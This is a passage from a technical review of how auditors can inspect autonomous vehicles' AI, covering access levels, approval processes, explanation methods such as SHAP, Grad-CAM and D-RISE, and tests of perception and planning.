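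| Attribution by covering or replacing parts of the input | Outputs for many altered inputs | A way to look for influential cues without opening the model |
| Attribution by gradients | Gradients, and for some methods activations | A quick map of sensitive regions; covering parts of the image is slower and coarser |
| Counterfactual explanation | Outputs, and a tool that generates realistic variants of a scene; gradients speed up the search | The smallest change that alters the decision |
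| Structural causal model | Logs of many runs with their conditions, and a graph | Estimates for changes that nobody can stage |
| Inspectable intermediate outputs | Internal logs | The means to tell a perception fault from a planning fault |
| Experiments on internal signals | Weights and activations | A check on whether the network's internal signal for "pedestrian" affects the plan |
| Reasoning trace | A model that produces language | The system's stated reasons |
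| Search of the training data | The data or a searchable index | Knowledge of which cues accompanied pedestrians in training |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why auditors need more than a system's outputs. A system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors rely on hunches about which ones matter. With only outputs, they also cannot study components separately. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's behaviour on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Casper and colleagues add that explanations produced from outputs alone are often unreliable.

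*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on any type of model, and their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. For a car, the results do so only if the test setup matches the vehicle that will go on sale. The pedestrian question shows that the two positions are compatible. The auditor can settle whether braking depends on the pedestrian by removing her from the scene, which requires access only to the system's outputs. Internal access and training data help more earlier, when the auditor is deciding which other cues to test.

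Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this trade-off outside driving. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the size of each auditor, how many queries it could make and how many of the audited model's layers it could see. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access. When the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another, access to internal layers was decisive. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the numbers do not carry over to cars. The results suggest, however, that an auditor who cannot get the weights might reasonably accept more simulator time instead if they trust the test setup, but not if they suspect manipulation.

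Manufacturers worry that access will expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. A car manufacturer could offer this on its own servers.

### What manufacturers hand over, and who finds out

From 2021 to 2024, the PRISSMA project worked out how French authorities might approve vehicles that rely on AI. In the process that Marliere and colleagues set out, a technical service audits the manufacturer under the authority's supervision. Two people spend three to four days on the audit and have up to 21 days to deliver the report. A manufacturer that scores below 80 has to start again.

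The manufacturer also fills in an information document, which PRISSMA adapted from EU Regulation 2022/1426. PRISSMA added an item on embedded AI, where the manufacturer states the type of AI, such as supervised or reinforcement learning, and whether it handles perception, planning or actuation. The manufacturer also supplies technical documentation for each AI system and evidence of quality management. Elsewhere, the report calls for an explanation of how the manufacturer processes data for its learning algorithms. No item in the information document covers weights, gradients, the training data itself or a copy of the model that the auditor could run.

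Like the EU's version, this document does not show which cues a network uses. To find out, the auditor would need at least a simulator connected to the real software. The technical documentation might contain more, but the manufacturer largely decides what goes in it. Similarly, outside auditors' access to the most advanced general-purpose AI models still depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

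Outsiders sometimes cannot find out what an authority asked. In April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted provisional approval to FSD (Supervised). EU member states will vote on whether to authorise it across the Union, but as of early October the vote was not due before December, according to Clubic. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that the committee responsible meets behind closed doors. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* added that stakeholders have no formal opportunity to receive proper information or raise questions. In June, its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) urged national ministers not to recognise the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered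 a set of questions.

The RDW defended its work in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had compared data from test vehicles using the system in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it, and had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. ETSC's criticism does not show that this assessment was wrong, but readers cannot tell what the approval proves without knowing which questions the runs addressed and what access the RDW had. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods because nobody can interpret their results otherwise. An ADS audit report could disclose both in half a page without revealing trade secrets.

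### The methods in use, and how SHAP works

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 84 papers that they had found through a database search in September 2023. They sorted the methods into five groups:

- models whose design makes them interpretable
- simpler models that imitate an opaque one
- interpretable monitors that check an opaque model while it runs
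- auxiliary explanations, such as heatmaps, that a model yields along with its output
- interpretable ways of generating difficult test scenarios

Heatmaps dominated the work on perception. Many came from Grad-CAM, which combines a network's activations and gradients to show which image regions influenced an output. Work on planning and prediction relied heavily on attention scores, the weights with which some networks combine parts of their input. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that attention scores may give plausible but unfaithful explanations, and that heatmaps can be fragile. Only five papers dealt with generating test scenarios, the work most directly useful to an auditor before deployment. The review describes the field as of 2023, before most work on vision-language-action models.

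SHAP is another widely used attribution method. It treats the input features as players in a team and divides the model's output among them. To score a feature, it measures how much the output changes when that feature joins a group of others, and averages the change over every order in which the features could join. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

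where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and v(S) is the output the model is expected to give when only the features in S are known. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this scene and its average output.

The result depends on how the analyst fills in the unknown features. Suppose a model ignores pedestrians and brakes at 5 metres per second squared whenever it detects a painted crossing. As in the invented log, half of all scenes have a painted crossing, and 90% of scenes with a pedestrian do. The analyst wants to explain the braking in a scene with both a pedestrian and a painted crossing.

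One form of SHAP fills in unknown features with values that usually accompany the known ones. The average output is 2.5. Knowing only that there is a pedestrian raises the expected output to 4.5, because a painted crossing is then likely. Knowing about the crossing raises it to 5, with or without the pedestrian. The pedestrian's score is therefore

½ × [(4.5 − 2.5) + (5 − 5)] = 1.0,

and the crossing's score is 1.5. The pedestrian receives 40% of the credit for braking that had nothing to do with her.

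The interventional form fills in unknown features from all scenes, whatever the known features are. Knowing about the pedestrian then leaves the expected output at 2.5, so her score is 0 and the crossing's is 2.5. An auditor who wants to know whether the car brakes for the pedestrian or for something that accompanies her needs the interventional form. However, it can feed the model combinations of features that never occur on a road.

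### A rubric for matching methods to evidence

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should choose an explanation method by the kind of evidence that safety standards demand rather than by its popularity. They worked from four voluntary publications: ISO 21448; ISO/PAS 8800; ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults in vehicle electronics; and AMLAS, University of York guidance on making the safety case for machine learning.

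The researchers turned passages from these publications into 19 criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, describes how a triggering condition exposes a weakness in an AI component, which causes an error that can spread through the system. It requires developers to analyse such errors. Criterion H1 therefore requires an explanation to contain a directed causal path from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour.

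The criteria cover seven stages of a system's life. The last column shows how far the best causal method leads the best non-causal one:

| Stage | Criteria | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | H1: directed chain of cause and effect; H2: size of the effect as a number; H3: control for factors that influence both cause and effect; H4: list of triggering conditions | +62.5% |
| Safety requirements definition | R1, R2 | 0 |
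| Data management | D1: gaps in the dataset; D2: completeness and representativeness; D3: link from triggering conditions to data requirements | +50% |
| Model development | M1 | None; reasoning traces score highest |
| Model verification | V1, V2 | 0 |
| Runtime monitoring | RT1: signal available while driving; RT2: detection of anomalies; RT3: continuously updated safety indicator | 0 |
| Incident investigation | I1: location of the fault; I2: root cause or symptom; I3: known or unknown trigger; I4: support for updating the safety case | +50% |

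Priyadershi and colleagues scored six methods on every criterion. A method gets 2 points if its type of output always contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it may contain it, and 0 if it cannot. SHAP gets 0 on H1, which requires arrows, because it produces a ranked list of features. The quality of the output does not count, so a causal graph with wrong arrows still gets 2.

| Method | Satisfies | Partial | Fails |
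|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing, which follows an effect back to its cause | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The researchers treat the structural causal model and causal tracing as causal and the other four methods as non-causal. For each stage they compute

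gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria).

For hazard identification, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. The same calculation gives (6 − 3)/6 = 50% for data management and (8 − 4)/8 = 50% for incident investigation. The paper concludes that a stage needs causal methods if the gap is at least 30%, which is true of only these three stages.

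Hazard identification and data management take place before deployment, so the conclusion matters to an auditor at that stage. Incident investigation mostly comes later, but an auditor can already apply its criteria to crashes and near misses during testing, and can check that the vehicle will record the data a later investigator would need.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

The same researchers tried three of the methods on one vision-language-action model and 1,996 recorded clips. They altered the clips in seven ways: brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, rain, motion blur and partly blocked sensors. Each clip was used once unaltered and 39 times with an alteration, at varying severity, which gave 79,840 rows of data. They measured how far each alteration moved the planned path.

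To apply SHAP, the researchers fitted a separate model that predicted these deviations from a set of features, including the severity of each alteration. When the path moved by more than a metre but the reasoning trace did not change, SHAP ranked the applied alteration among the top five features 52.9% of the time. In one of these cases, the car was approaching a stop signal in an artificially brightened scene and its path moved by more than 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The separate model explained only about 12% of the variation in the deviations, so some of SHAP's errors may come from the model's poor fit rather than from SHAP itself.

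An algorithm drew the structural causal model's graph from the data, adding an arrow only where a statistical test found a clear enough dependence. At the strict setting the researchers used, arrows linked only brightness, darkness and noise to the car's path. A looser setting added fog, but no setting they tried added motion blur, rain or blocked sensors. The researchers also tested whether they could use signals further along in the system to diagnose the cause of a deviation. They were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common cause.

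A plain comparison of the altered clips with the originals found an effect for all seven types of alteration, so Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the arrows missing from the fitted graph to the statistical test and the way they encoded the data. An auditor who relied on the graph would have concluded that rain and blocked sensors made no difference to this model.

### How far the rubric's conclusion holds

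The four researchers scored the methods themselves, and all of them work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the driving model and the data for the pilot. They disclose this and plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original scores. They checked that lowering any single score by one point would leave all three verdicts unchanged, but two such changes can overturn a verdict. If the structural causal model lost one point on each of two criteria, the gap would fall to 17% at data management and 25% at incident investigation, both below the 30% threshold. Hazard identification would still pass, at 37.5%. Disagreement this large is plausible because the researchers acknowledge that five criteria (H2, H3, I2, D2 and D3) rest on their own interpretation of the clauses.

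The researchers also interpret a standard's request for a cause-and-effect analysis as meaning causation in Pearl's sense, with interventions and counterfactuals. An engineer might read the same clause as asking for a well-argued account of how a fault leads to a hazard, which a good team could produce from a fault tree and some tests. The researchers concede that other readings would favour causal methods less.

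The claim that SHAP can only express associations is too broad, because interventional SHAP sets the model's inputs directly and can give an effect size, at least for changes to those inputs. It still produces no causal chain, so it cannot show how rain leads to a blurred image and then a missed pedestrian. If SHAP therefore received full marks on H2 instead of none, its total for hazard identification would be at most 5, and the gap would still be at least 37.5%. The same correction on I2 could reduce the gap at incident investigation to 25%.

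The most serious problem is that the rubric leaves out controlled changes to the input. The researchers altered the clips themselves and compared each one with its own original, so the difference directly measures the effect of an intervention, although they call the comparison a correlational screen. The comparison satisfies H2 without a graph, and in the pilot it did better than the fitted structural causal model. An auditor who can alter the input does not need a structural causal model to measure an effect. Such a model is useful when the auditor needs to know the steps between cause and effect, or has only logs from drives that nobody can repeat.

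SHAP's popularity, which Priyadershi and colleagues criticise, is also less clear than they suggest. They cite Kuznietsov and colleagues' review to support the claim that SHAP is the most frequent method. However, the review's summary of simpler models that imitate opaque ones lists SHAP for only three papers, while heatmaps and attention appear throughout the other categories. Priyadershi and colleagues also write that structural causal models appear nowhere in the surveyed work, although the review does include related approaches, such as a system that simulates counterfactual worlds to find the causes of a planner's decisions.

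For *The contribution of XAI for the safe development and certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in AI, explainable AI and certification. The experts considered explanation methods useful during development because they can reveal biases and failures. They expected the methods to have little effect on certification because it depends on complete and correct information about a system. This objection applies when a manufacturer offers an explanation as proof, but it is weaker when an auditor uses one to decide what to test.

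### Applying the choice to the pedestrian claim

An auditor with access to the training data can first count how often pedestrians appear in it without a painted crossing. If such scenes are rare, the system may be relying on the crossing as a cue. Heatmaps or interventional SHAP may suggest other cues, such as a stopped car or a street lamp. Neither method has to be right every time, because the auditor will test each possible cue by changing it and keeping the rest of the scene the same.

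A scene with a pedestrian and three other possible triggers for braking, each present or absent, has 16 versions. Replaying each version ten times takes 160 runs, or 80 minutes of simulator time at 30 seconds a run. Two auditors could test dozens of scenes this way in PRISSMA's three to four days, provided that the manufacturer has connected its software to the simulator before they arrive. If the car brakes for a painted crossing whether or not anyone is on it, and fails to brake for a person where there is no crossing, the claim that it brakes for pedestrians is false for streets without painted crossings.

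## Auditing what the system perceives

If a car's logs show that it failed to brake because its software missed a pedestrian, the auditor needs to know which cues the detector relies on to recognize pedestrians, and where in the operational design domain (ODD) people appear without those cues.

An object detector turns sensor data into boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. It first produces many candidate boxes and drops those that score below a threshold. Where several candidates overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression.

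A European Commission workshop report by Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023), *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, stated that nobody had yet developed a scientifically sound way to audit AI driving decisions. The workshop's experts saw a clear use for explanations in helping to verify that a vehicle passed a difficult test because it recognised the scenario rather than something artificial in the test conditions.

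### Choosing which detections to explain

It is better to divide the ODD into scenarios, for instance by light, distance and how much of the person is hidden, and to draw detections at random from each. An auditor who picks the most striking heatmaps instead will learn little about the detector. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026), which presents a detector for drones, chose its illustrations fairly by fixing a selection rule before rendering any image. It divided the targets into quarters by size and took from each the detection whose accuracy was closest to the median.

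The sample should include false alarms and missed pedestrians as well as correct detections. Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, can hide individual misses because it averages over classes. For this reason, *LFA* (2026), which describes a monitor for driving detectors, counts a frame as an error if even one labelled object has no matching detection. A match must have the same class and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, where IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

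### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method behind many of the heatmaps in driving research. It works on convolutional networks, which compute feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern occurs in each part of the image. The analyst chooses an output y, such as the score for "pedestrian", and calculates how y responds to a small change in each cell of each feature map Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer. Averaging these gradients over the Z cells of a map gives that map's weight:

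αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to head-and-shoulder shapes and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to tree trunks and has a weight of −0.2. A cell over the pedestrian, with values of 4 and 1, gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell over a tree, with values of 0 and 3, gets −0.6. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because they wanted to show only what supports the chosen class. An auditor who wants to know what lowered a pedestrian's score should keep the negative values.

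Grad-CAM takes little computation, only one run of the network and part of a backward pass. But the heatmap is only as fine as the feature maps, which had 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so a distant pedestrian may fit inside a single cell.

The method also works less well on object detectors than on image classifiers, which its inventors mainly used it for. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied it to YOLOv3, then a common detector. The heatmap for one person highlighted all objects of similar classes in the picture, so it could not show what led the detector to that person's box. A class score also gives no information about why the detector placed the box where it did.

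### D-RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed an alternative, D-RISE, that needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It builds on Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's *RISE* (2018), which explains image classifiers by hiding random parts of the picture and recording the effect. D-RISE does the same for a box:

1. Make N random masks. Each starts as a small grid, for example 16 × 16, in which every cell is visible with probability p (usually 0.5). Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount.
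2. Run the detector on each masked image and collect its candidate boxes.
3. Compare every candidate j with the target detection t, the one to be explained: s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ. Here P is the list of class probabilities, cos measures how similar two such lists are, and O is the detector's score for whether the box contains any object at all. Detectors without such a score omit O.
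4. Give mask i the weight wᵢ, the highest similarity that any candidate reaches.
5. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its weight: H = Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ.

For example, if a mask hides a lamp post behind the pedestrian, the best remaining candidate might score 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77. If another mask hides her head and shoulders, the best might score 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Over thousands of masks, the pixels that must be visible for the system to detect her end up with the highest totals.

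An auditor who wants to measure how much attribution falls inside a box has to correct these totals first. Even an irrelevant pixel is visible in a fraction p of the N masks, so its total is about N × p × w̄, where w̄ is the average weight. The auditor should subtract this baseline and use the excess per visible mask, H/(N × p) − w̄. Suppose w̄ is 0.40, pixels in the pedestrian's box average 0.55 when visible, and the box covers 2% of the image. Without the correction, the box would hold less than 3% of the total even if nothing outside it mattered. The auditor should also set a cut-off in advance and ignore values below it, because random sampling produces small values everywhere.

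At 50 milliseconds per run, 5,000 masks take 250 seconds. The same runs can be used for every detection in the image, since only the comparison in step 3 changes. On a 2017-generation graphics processor, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, another detector. At 250 seconds each, 400 images would take 28 hours on one processor or less than three hours on ten. Small pedestrians take longer because they need a finer grid, which needs more masks to give a clear result. On a camera image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, each cell of a 16 × 16 grid covers about 120 × 67 pixels.

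The extra computation produces more precise maps. In a test that checks whether the map's brightest point lies on the object, D-RISE succeeded for 85% of YOLOv3's detections and Grad-CAM for 42%. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with Grounding DINO, a newer detector that accepts text prompts. Random masking succeeded in 95% of cases and Grad-CAM in 17%. However, this test favours maps that match people's expectations, so it would penalise a faithful map of a detector that uses a shortcut.

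### A worked example: pedestrians by day and by night

In this hypothetical example, an auditor samples 200 daytime and 200 night-time pedestrian detections, matched by distance and box size, and computes a D-RISE map for each.

| Share of attribution | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the pedestrian's box | 74% | 41% |
| On the road surface around the box | 6% | 38% |
| Elsewhere | 20% | 21% |

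At night, much of the attribution falls on the road around the pedestrian. The auditor checks a random sample of these images and finds that most of the people are standing under a lit street lamp. The auditor hypothesizes that the detector relies on the lit patch of road at night, perhaps because most pedestrians in the night-time training data stood under lamps.

The maps cannot confirm this. A lower share inside the box could simply mean that clothing has little contrast in the dark. So the auditor edits 100 of the night scenes, leaving the pedestrian's own pixels unchanged wherever she remains in the scene:

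| Version of the scene | Detector reports a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Original | 96 of 100 |
| Lit patch darkened | 58 of 100 |
| Equal area of road elsewhere altered by the same amount | 94 of 100 |
| Lit patch kept, pedestrian removed | 9 of 100 |

Darkening the patch eliminates 38 detections, while altering another piece of road eliminates two. The detector therefore needs the lit patch in more than a third of these scenes, although the patch alone rarely produces a false alarm. However, a brightly lit person on a dark road looks unnatural, so the detector may be reacting to the editing. The auditor can test this on a track with a shielded lamp that lights a dummy but not the road.

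Detectors can sometimes use context safely. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used taps to find sinks and ski poles to find skis. Relying on context becomes dangerous when the ODD includes objects that appear without it, such as pedestrians on unlit roads. The numbers in the first table are also weaker evidence than they seem if the 400 detections come from only a few drives, because frames from one drive resemble each other. The auditor should sample many drives and compare results between them.

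### Finding shortcuts in many maps

Here the auditor found the lamplight by comparing two conditions chosen in advance. Clustering can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. The auditor crops each map around its box with some margin, scales the crops to one size, and uses an algorithm to group similar maps. The auditor should then examine any small group with an unusual pattern.

The best-known success dates from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the maps of an image classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues recount that one cluster revealed the classifier was relying on a watermark in some pictures of a widely used dataset. They found no such anomaly when they clustered their own maps for detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The clusters mostly separated mirror images, such as giraffes facing left and right.

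Averaging the maps is simpler and can also work. Petsiuk and colleagues planted a defect by adding a coloured dot to the training images, at the top left corner of every box around a fire hydrant. The average map for hydrants then showed a bright spot in that corner. But they knew what to look for, and the dot was always in the same place. Averaging or clustering aligned maps is unlikely to reveal a cue whose position varies, such as a painted crossing that may be in front of, behind or beside a pedestrian.

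Concept-based methods can handle a varying position because they look for the crossing itself, wherever it is. According to *InfoCons* (2025), concepts for images may be attributes that people have labelled or patches that an algorithm has discovered. In one common approach, the auditor collects pictures with and without painted crossings, all of them free of people, and records the network's internal activations for each. A simple classifier trained on these activations gives a direction v that points from "no crossing" to "crossing". For each picture of a pedestrian, the auditor then computes

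S = ∇y · v,

where ∇y is the gradient of the pedestrian score with respect to the activations. If S is positive, making the activations more crossing-like raises the score. The auditor compares the share of positive results with the share for directions obtained from random groups of pictures, since some positive results will occur by chance.

This requires access to the network's internals and a list of concepts to test, so it will not find a cue that nobody has listed. Methods that discover concepts automatically don't need a list, but they can have a different bias. *InfoCons*, which explains models of 3D point data, looks for concepts that are faithful to the model and agree with people's prior ideas. The second condition helps readers, but it could filter out the strange cues an auditor most wants to find.

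### The traffic-sign audit

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the few worked audits of a perception model. The researchers came from the car parts supplier ZF, the German Federal Office for Information Security and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. They proposed 50 technical requirements and tried three of them on their own network, which they had trained to recognise 43 classes of German traffic sign. The network received pictures already cropped to the sign, as a separate detector would supply them.

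| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7: performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy in simulated heavy rain, which must exceed 90% | 79% on 2,580 images: fail |
| 30: training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Separate datasets: pass |
| 33: explanations help compare the trained model with its intended design | Grad-CAM on 60 random images per class | Attribution in the centre of the image: pass |

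Under Requirement 33, the decision should depend on the sign's figure, colour or shape, which covers nearly everything on a sign. The sign filled the centre of the cropped pictures, so a bright centre gave some assurance that the network was not relying on the background, but it did not show which part of the sign mattered. Ordinary accuracy can sometimes show more. German speed limit signs differ only in their numbers, so a network that reliably tells 30 from 80 on independent data must be using the number, unless it can infer the limit from the background.

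The rain test found the more serious weakness without an explanation method. Alagarswamy and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to randomly chosen images from the dataset but did not use it to investigate the errors in rain. Comparing the maps for rainy images the network got right with those for images it got wrong might have suggested a cause, such as streaks over the figure. They could then have tested that cause by moving the streaks. They also set no numerical limit for Requirement 33, although they noted that an automatic test could check how much background information the network uses. One such measure would be the share of attribution inside the box, as in the pedestrian example.

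The audit was presented as a first demonstration on a simple driver-assistance function, with thresholds chosen as examples. It shows that an auditor can include an explanation in a pass/fail procedure, but a pass is useful only if a faulty model would fail.

### Missed objects

The most dangerous perception error is a missed object, which leaves no detection to explain. Before computing any explanation map, an auditor who can see the candidate boxes should find out where in the process each object was lost. *SparseVoxelDet* reports this breakdown for a drone detector's 15,215 misses. In 67.6% of them, a candidate was in the right place but scored below the threshold. In another 21.7% the box was badly placed, and in 8.7% non-maximum suppression had removed the candidate. The remaining 302 misses, or 2.0%, had no overlapping candidate. In all 302, the sensor had recorded nothing inside the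 target's box, so no explanation of the network could account for them. The proportions will differ for pedestrians and cameras, but the same breakdown applies.

For the remaining cases, the auditor can still use D-RISE, because the target in step 3 does not have to come from the detector. It can be the box where the pedestrian should have been detected. Petsiuk and colleagues tried this on a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that such a map points to a failure in later processing, such as non-maximum suppression, while a map with no relevant region points to a model that never learned the necessary features.

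These maps are less reliable than maps of successful detections. Gu and colleagues tested several methods on Grounding DINO by revealing the image piece by piece, starting with the regions that each method ranked highest, and measuring how quickly the right detection appeared. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Detected objects | Missed objects | Detector runs per missed object |
|---|---|---|---|
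| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.08 | Not reported |
| ODAM, a gradient method for single objects | 0.31 | 0.07 | Not reported |
| Random masking | 0.44 | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| Exhaustive step-by-step search | 0.55 | 0.21 | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin | 0.51 | 0.22 | 2,160 |

PhaseWin, Gu and colleagues' method, repeatedly adds the image region that most improves the response but skips regions that look unpromising. It outperforms masking partly because it searches for an ordering that does well on this kind of test. All the methods lost more than half of their score when the detector missed the object. In crowds, D-RISE may also explain the wrong person, because a detected neighbour whose box overlaps the missed pedestrian's may supply the most similar candidate.

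An auditor can also create a missed detection by inserting a pedestrian into an empty scene, then subtract the map for the empty scene from the map for the edited one. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) used this method in radio astronomy, with artificial signals. For one kind of signal that the network had missed, the difference between the maps followed the inserted line, so the network had responded to the signal without reporting it. In 10 of 12 samples, erasing the highest-ranked regions raised the detection score more than erasing random ones, which suggests that the network counted those regions as evidence against a signal. The samples were small and consisted of the lowest-scoring misses. In driving, an inserted pedestrian may also look artificial enough to change the result.

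Written explanations of missed detections are easier to produce but harder to trust. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for finding groups of images on which a vision model fails, describes possible causes in sentences. For one undetected dog, it listed an object blocking the view, the dog's partial visibility, dark lighting and the close-up framing. Its developers marked some of the tool's other explanations as obviously incorrect. An auditor could treat the four causes listed for the dog as hypotheses and alter the image to test each one.

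Auditing perception depends on knowing which objects were there. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that in 600 reviewed images from KITTI, a well-known driving dataset, the original labels omitted 41.5% of the objects and the corrected labels still omitted 11.6%. An auditor can find some unlabelled pedestrians by working backwards through a recording, since a person whom the system detects at 20 metres was usually also present a second earlier. The audit still misses people whom the system never detects and nobody has labelled.

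### Lidar and fused sensors

*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) is a counterpart to D-RISE for lidar. It removes random groups of points from a scan and measures how similar each detection remains to the original. A point's importance is the average similarity over the samples that include it. Distant objects have far fewer points, so the method keeps a larger proportion of their points. Otherwise the detector would almost never find distant objects and almost always find near ones, which wouldn't show which points matter. Processing one scan with 3,000 samples took about 50 seconds.

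Schinagl and colleagues found that the head and shoulders mattered most for detecting pedestrians in every detector they tested, so an auditor has good reason to test pedestrians whose heads are hidden. The researchers also found detections in boxes that contained no lidar points, and used the attribution maps to trace these to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground. This is a problem for their method because it removes points, and a detector may mistake the resulting gaps for evidence of an object.

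Researchers have paid less attention to explaining lidar models than image models. *Explainable LiDAR 3D Point Cloud Segmentation and Clustering* (2025) still describes the area as little explored. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) combined attributions from many scenes into one map for each class of object, much like the average maps for camera images.

Many vehicles merge several cameras, or cameras and lidar, into a single representation of their surroundings, often a top-down grid called a bird's-eye view. A heatmap over one camera image therefore covers only part of the evidence. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) presented a method that produces heatmaps across all of a 3D detector's cameras. The heatmaps were coarse, and the method worked only for detections above the confidence threshold, so it could not explain why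 the detector missed an object.

To find out how much each sensor contributes, the auditor can hide the pedestrian from one sensor at a time and then from both. In this invented example, the order of the tests matters:

| Pedestrian present in | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 97% |
| Lidar only | 95% |
| Camera only | 62% |
| Neither | 1% |

The camera alone finds 62% of pedestrians, but hiding a pedestrian from it lowers the detection rate by only two percentage points when the lidar can still detect her. The auditor should repeat the test at several distances. *3DPillars* (2025), which presents a lidar detector, lists distant objects with only a handful of points and the lack of colour and texture as weaknesses. The test is limited because a person on a road is rarely visible to the lidar but invisible to the camera, so the system may respond in ways it never would in traffic.

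### From a frame to a track

A planner usually acts on tracks, which connect detections of the same object over time and are often created in a separate step. In *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026), for example, a neural network detects objects in each frame, and a conventional algorithm links them across frames by predicting where each object should appear next. A heatmap for one frame explains the network's detections but not how the algorithm linked them. In the Tempe crash, heatmaps of the individual detections could all have been correct without showing that Uber's software discarded the woman's tracking history whenever it reclassified her.

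An auditor can apply D-RISE to a whole clip by choosing the track as the output and measuring whether it persists when masks hide parts of the scene. If each of 20 frames takes 50 milliseconds to process, 5,000 masks take about 83 minutes. The masks also have to follow the moving object, or they will hide a different part of it in each frame. It is often faster to change the class in one frame of the logged detections from "bicycle" to "other", replay them through the tracking software, and check whether the predicted path changes. This test takes seconds and needs no neural network, but it is possible only if the manufacturer's system has a separate tracker and the auditor can feed it altered detections.

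## Auditing how the system plans

A planner's output is harder to grade than a detector's, because several plans may be right. A detector that misses a pedestrian has made an error, but a car behind a slow cyclist can either wait or pass on the left. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which presents a way to correct planners after training, generated alternative actions for driving scenes and found that they fell into several distinct groups. Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one, such as a path that starts to pass the cyclist but runs into her.

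The question "Why did the car choose this path?" has no clear answer until the auditor names an alternative, as in "Why did the car pass instead of waiting?", which is easier to test. If the planner produces only waypoints, the auditor can derive a yes/no outcome from them, such as whether the path enters the neighbouring lane within three seconds.

Planning is also harder to explain than detection because other road users react to the car and each action changes what the car sees next. A car that brakes half a second late is closer to the pedestrian in the next image than the human drivers in its training data ever were, so it makes its next decision in an unfamiliar situation. A correct explanation of one decision can therefore miss a fault that builds up over several.

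### Replay and closed-loop simulation

In an open-loop test, the simplest kind of replay, the tester feeds recorded images to the software and compares each plan with what the human driver did. The car does not follow the plans, so they do not affect which image comes next.

Open-loop tests are good for isolating causes because the plan cannot affect the next image, but for the same reason they are poor at showing the plan's consequences. If the tester lets the car follow its plan while the surrounding traffic still follows the recording, the results can make the ADS look more dangerous or safer than it is. A car that brakes for a pedestrian may be hit from behind by a recorded car, even though a real driver would have stopped. A recorded driver who made room for a careful human will make the same room for an ADS that cuts in.

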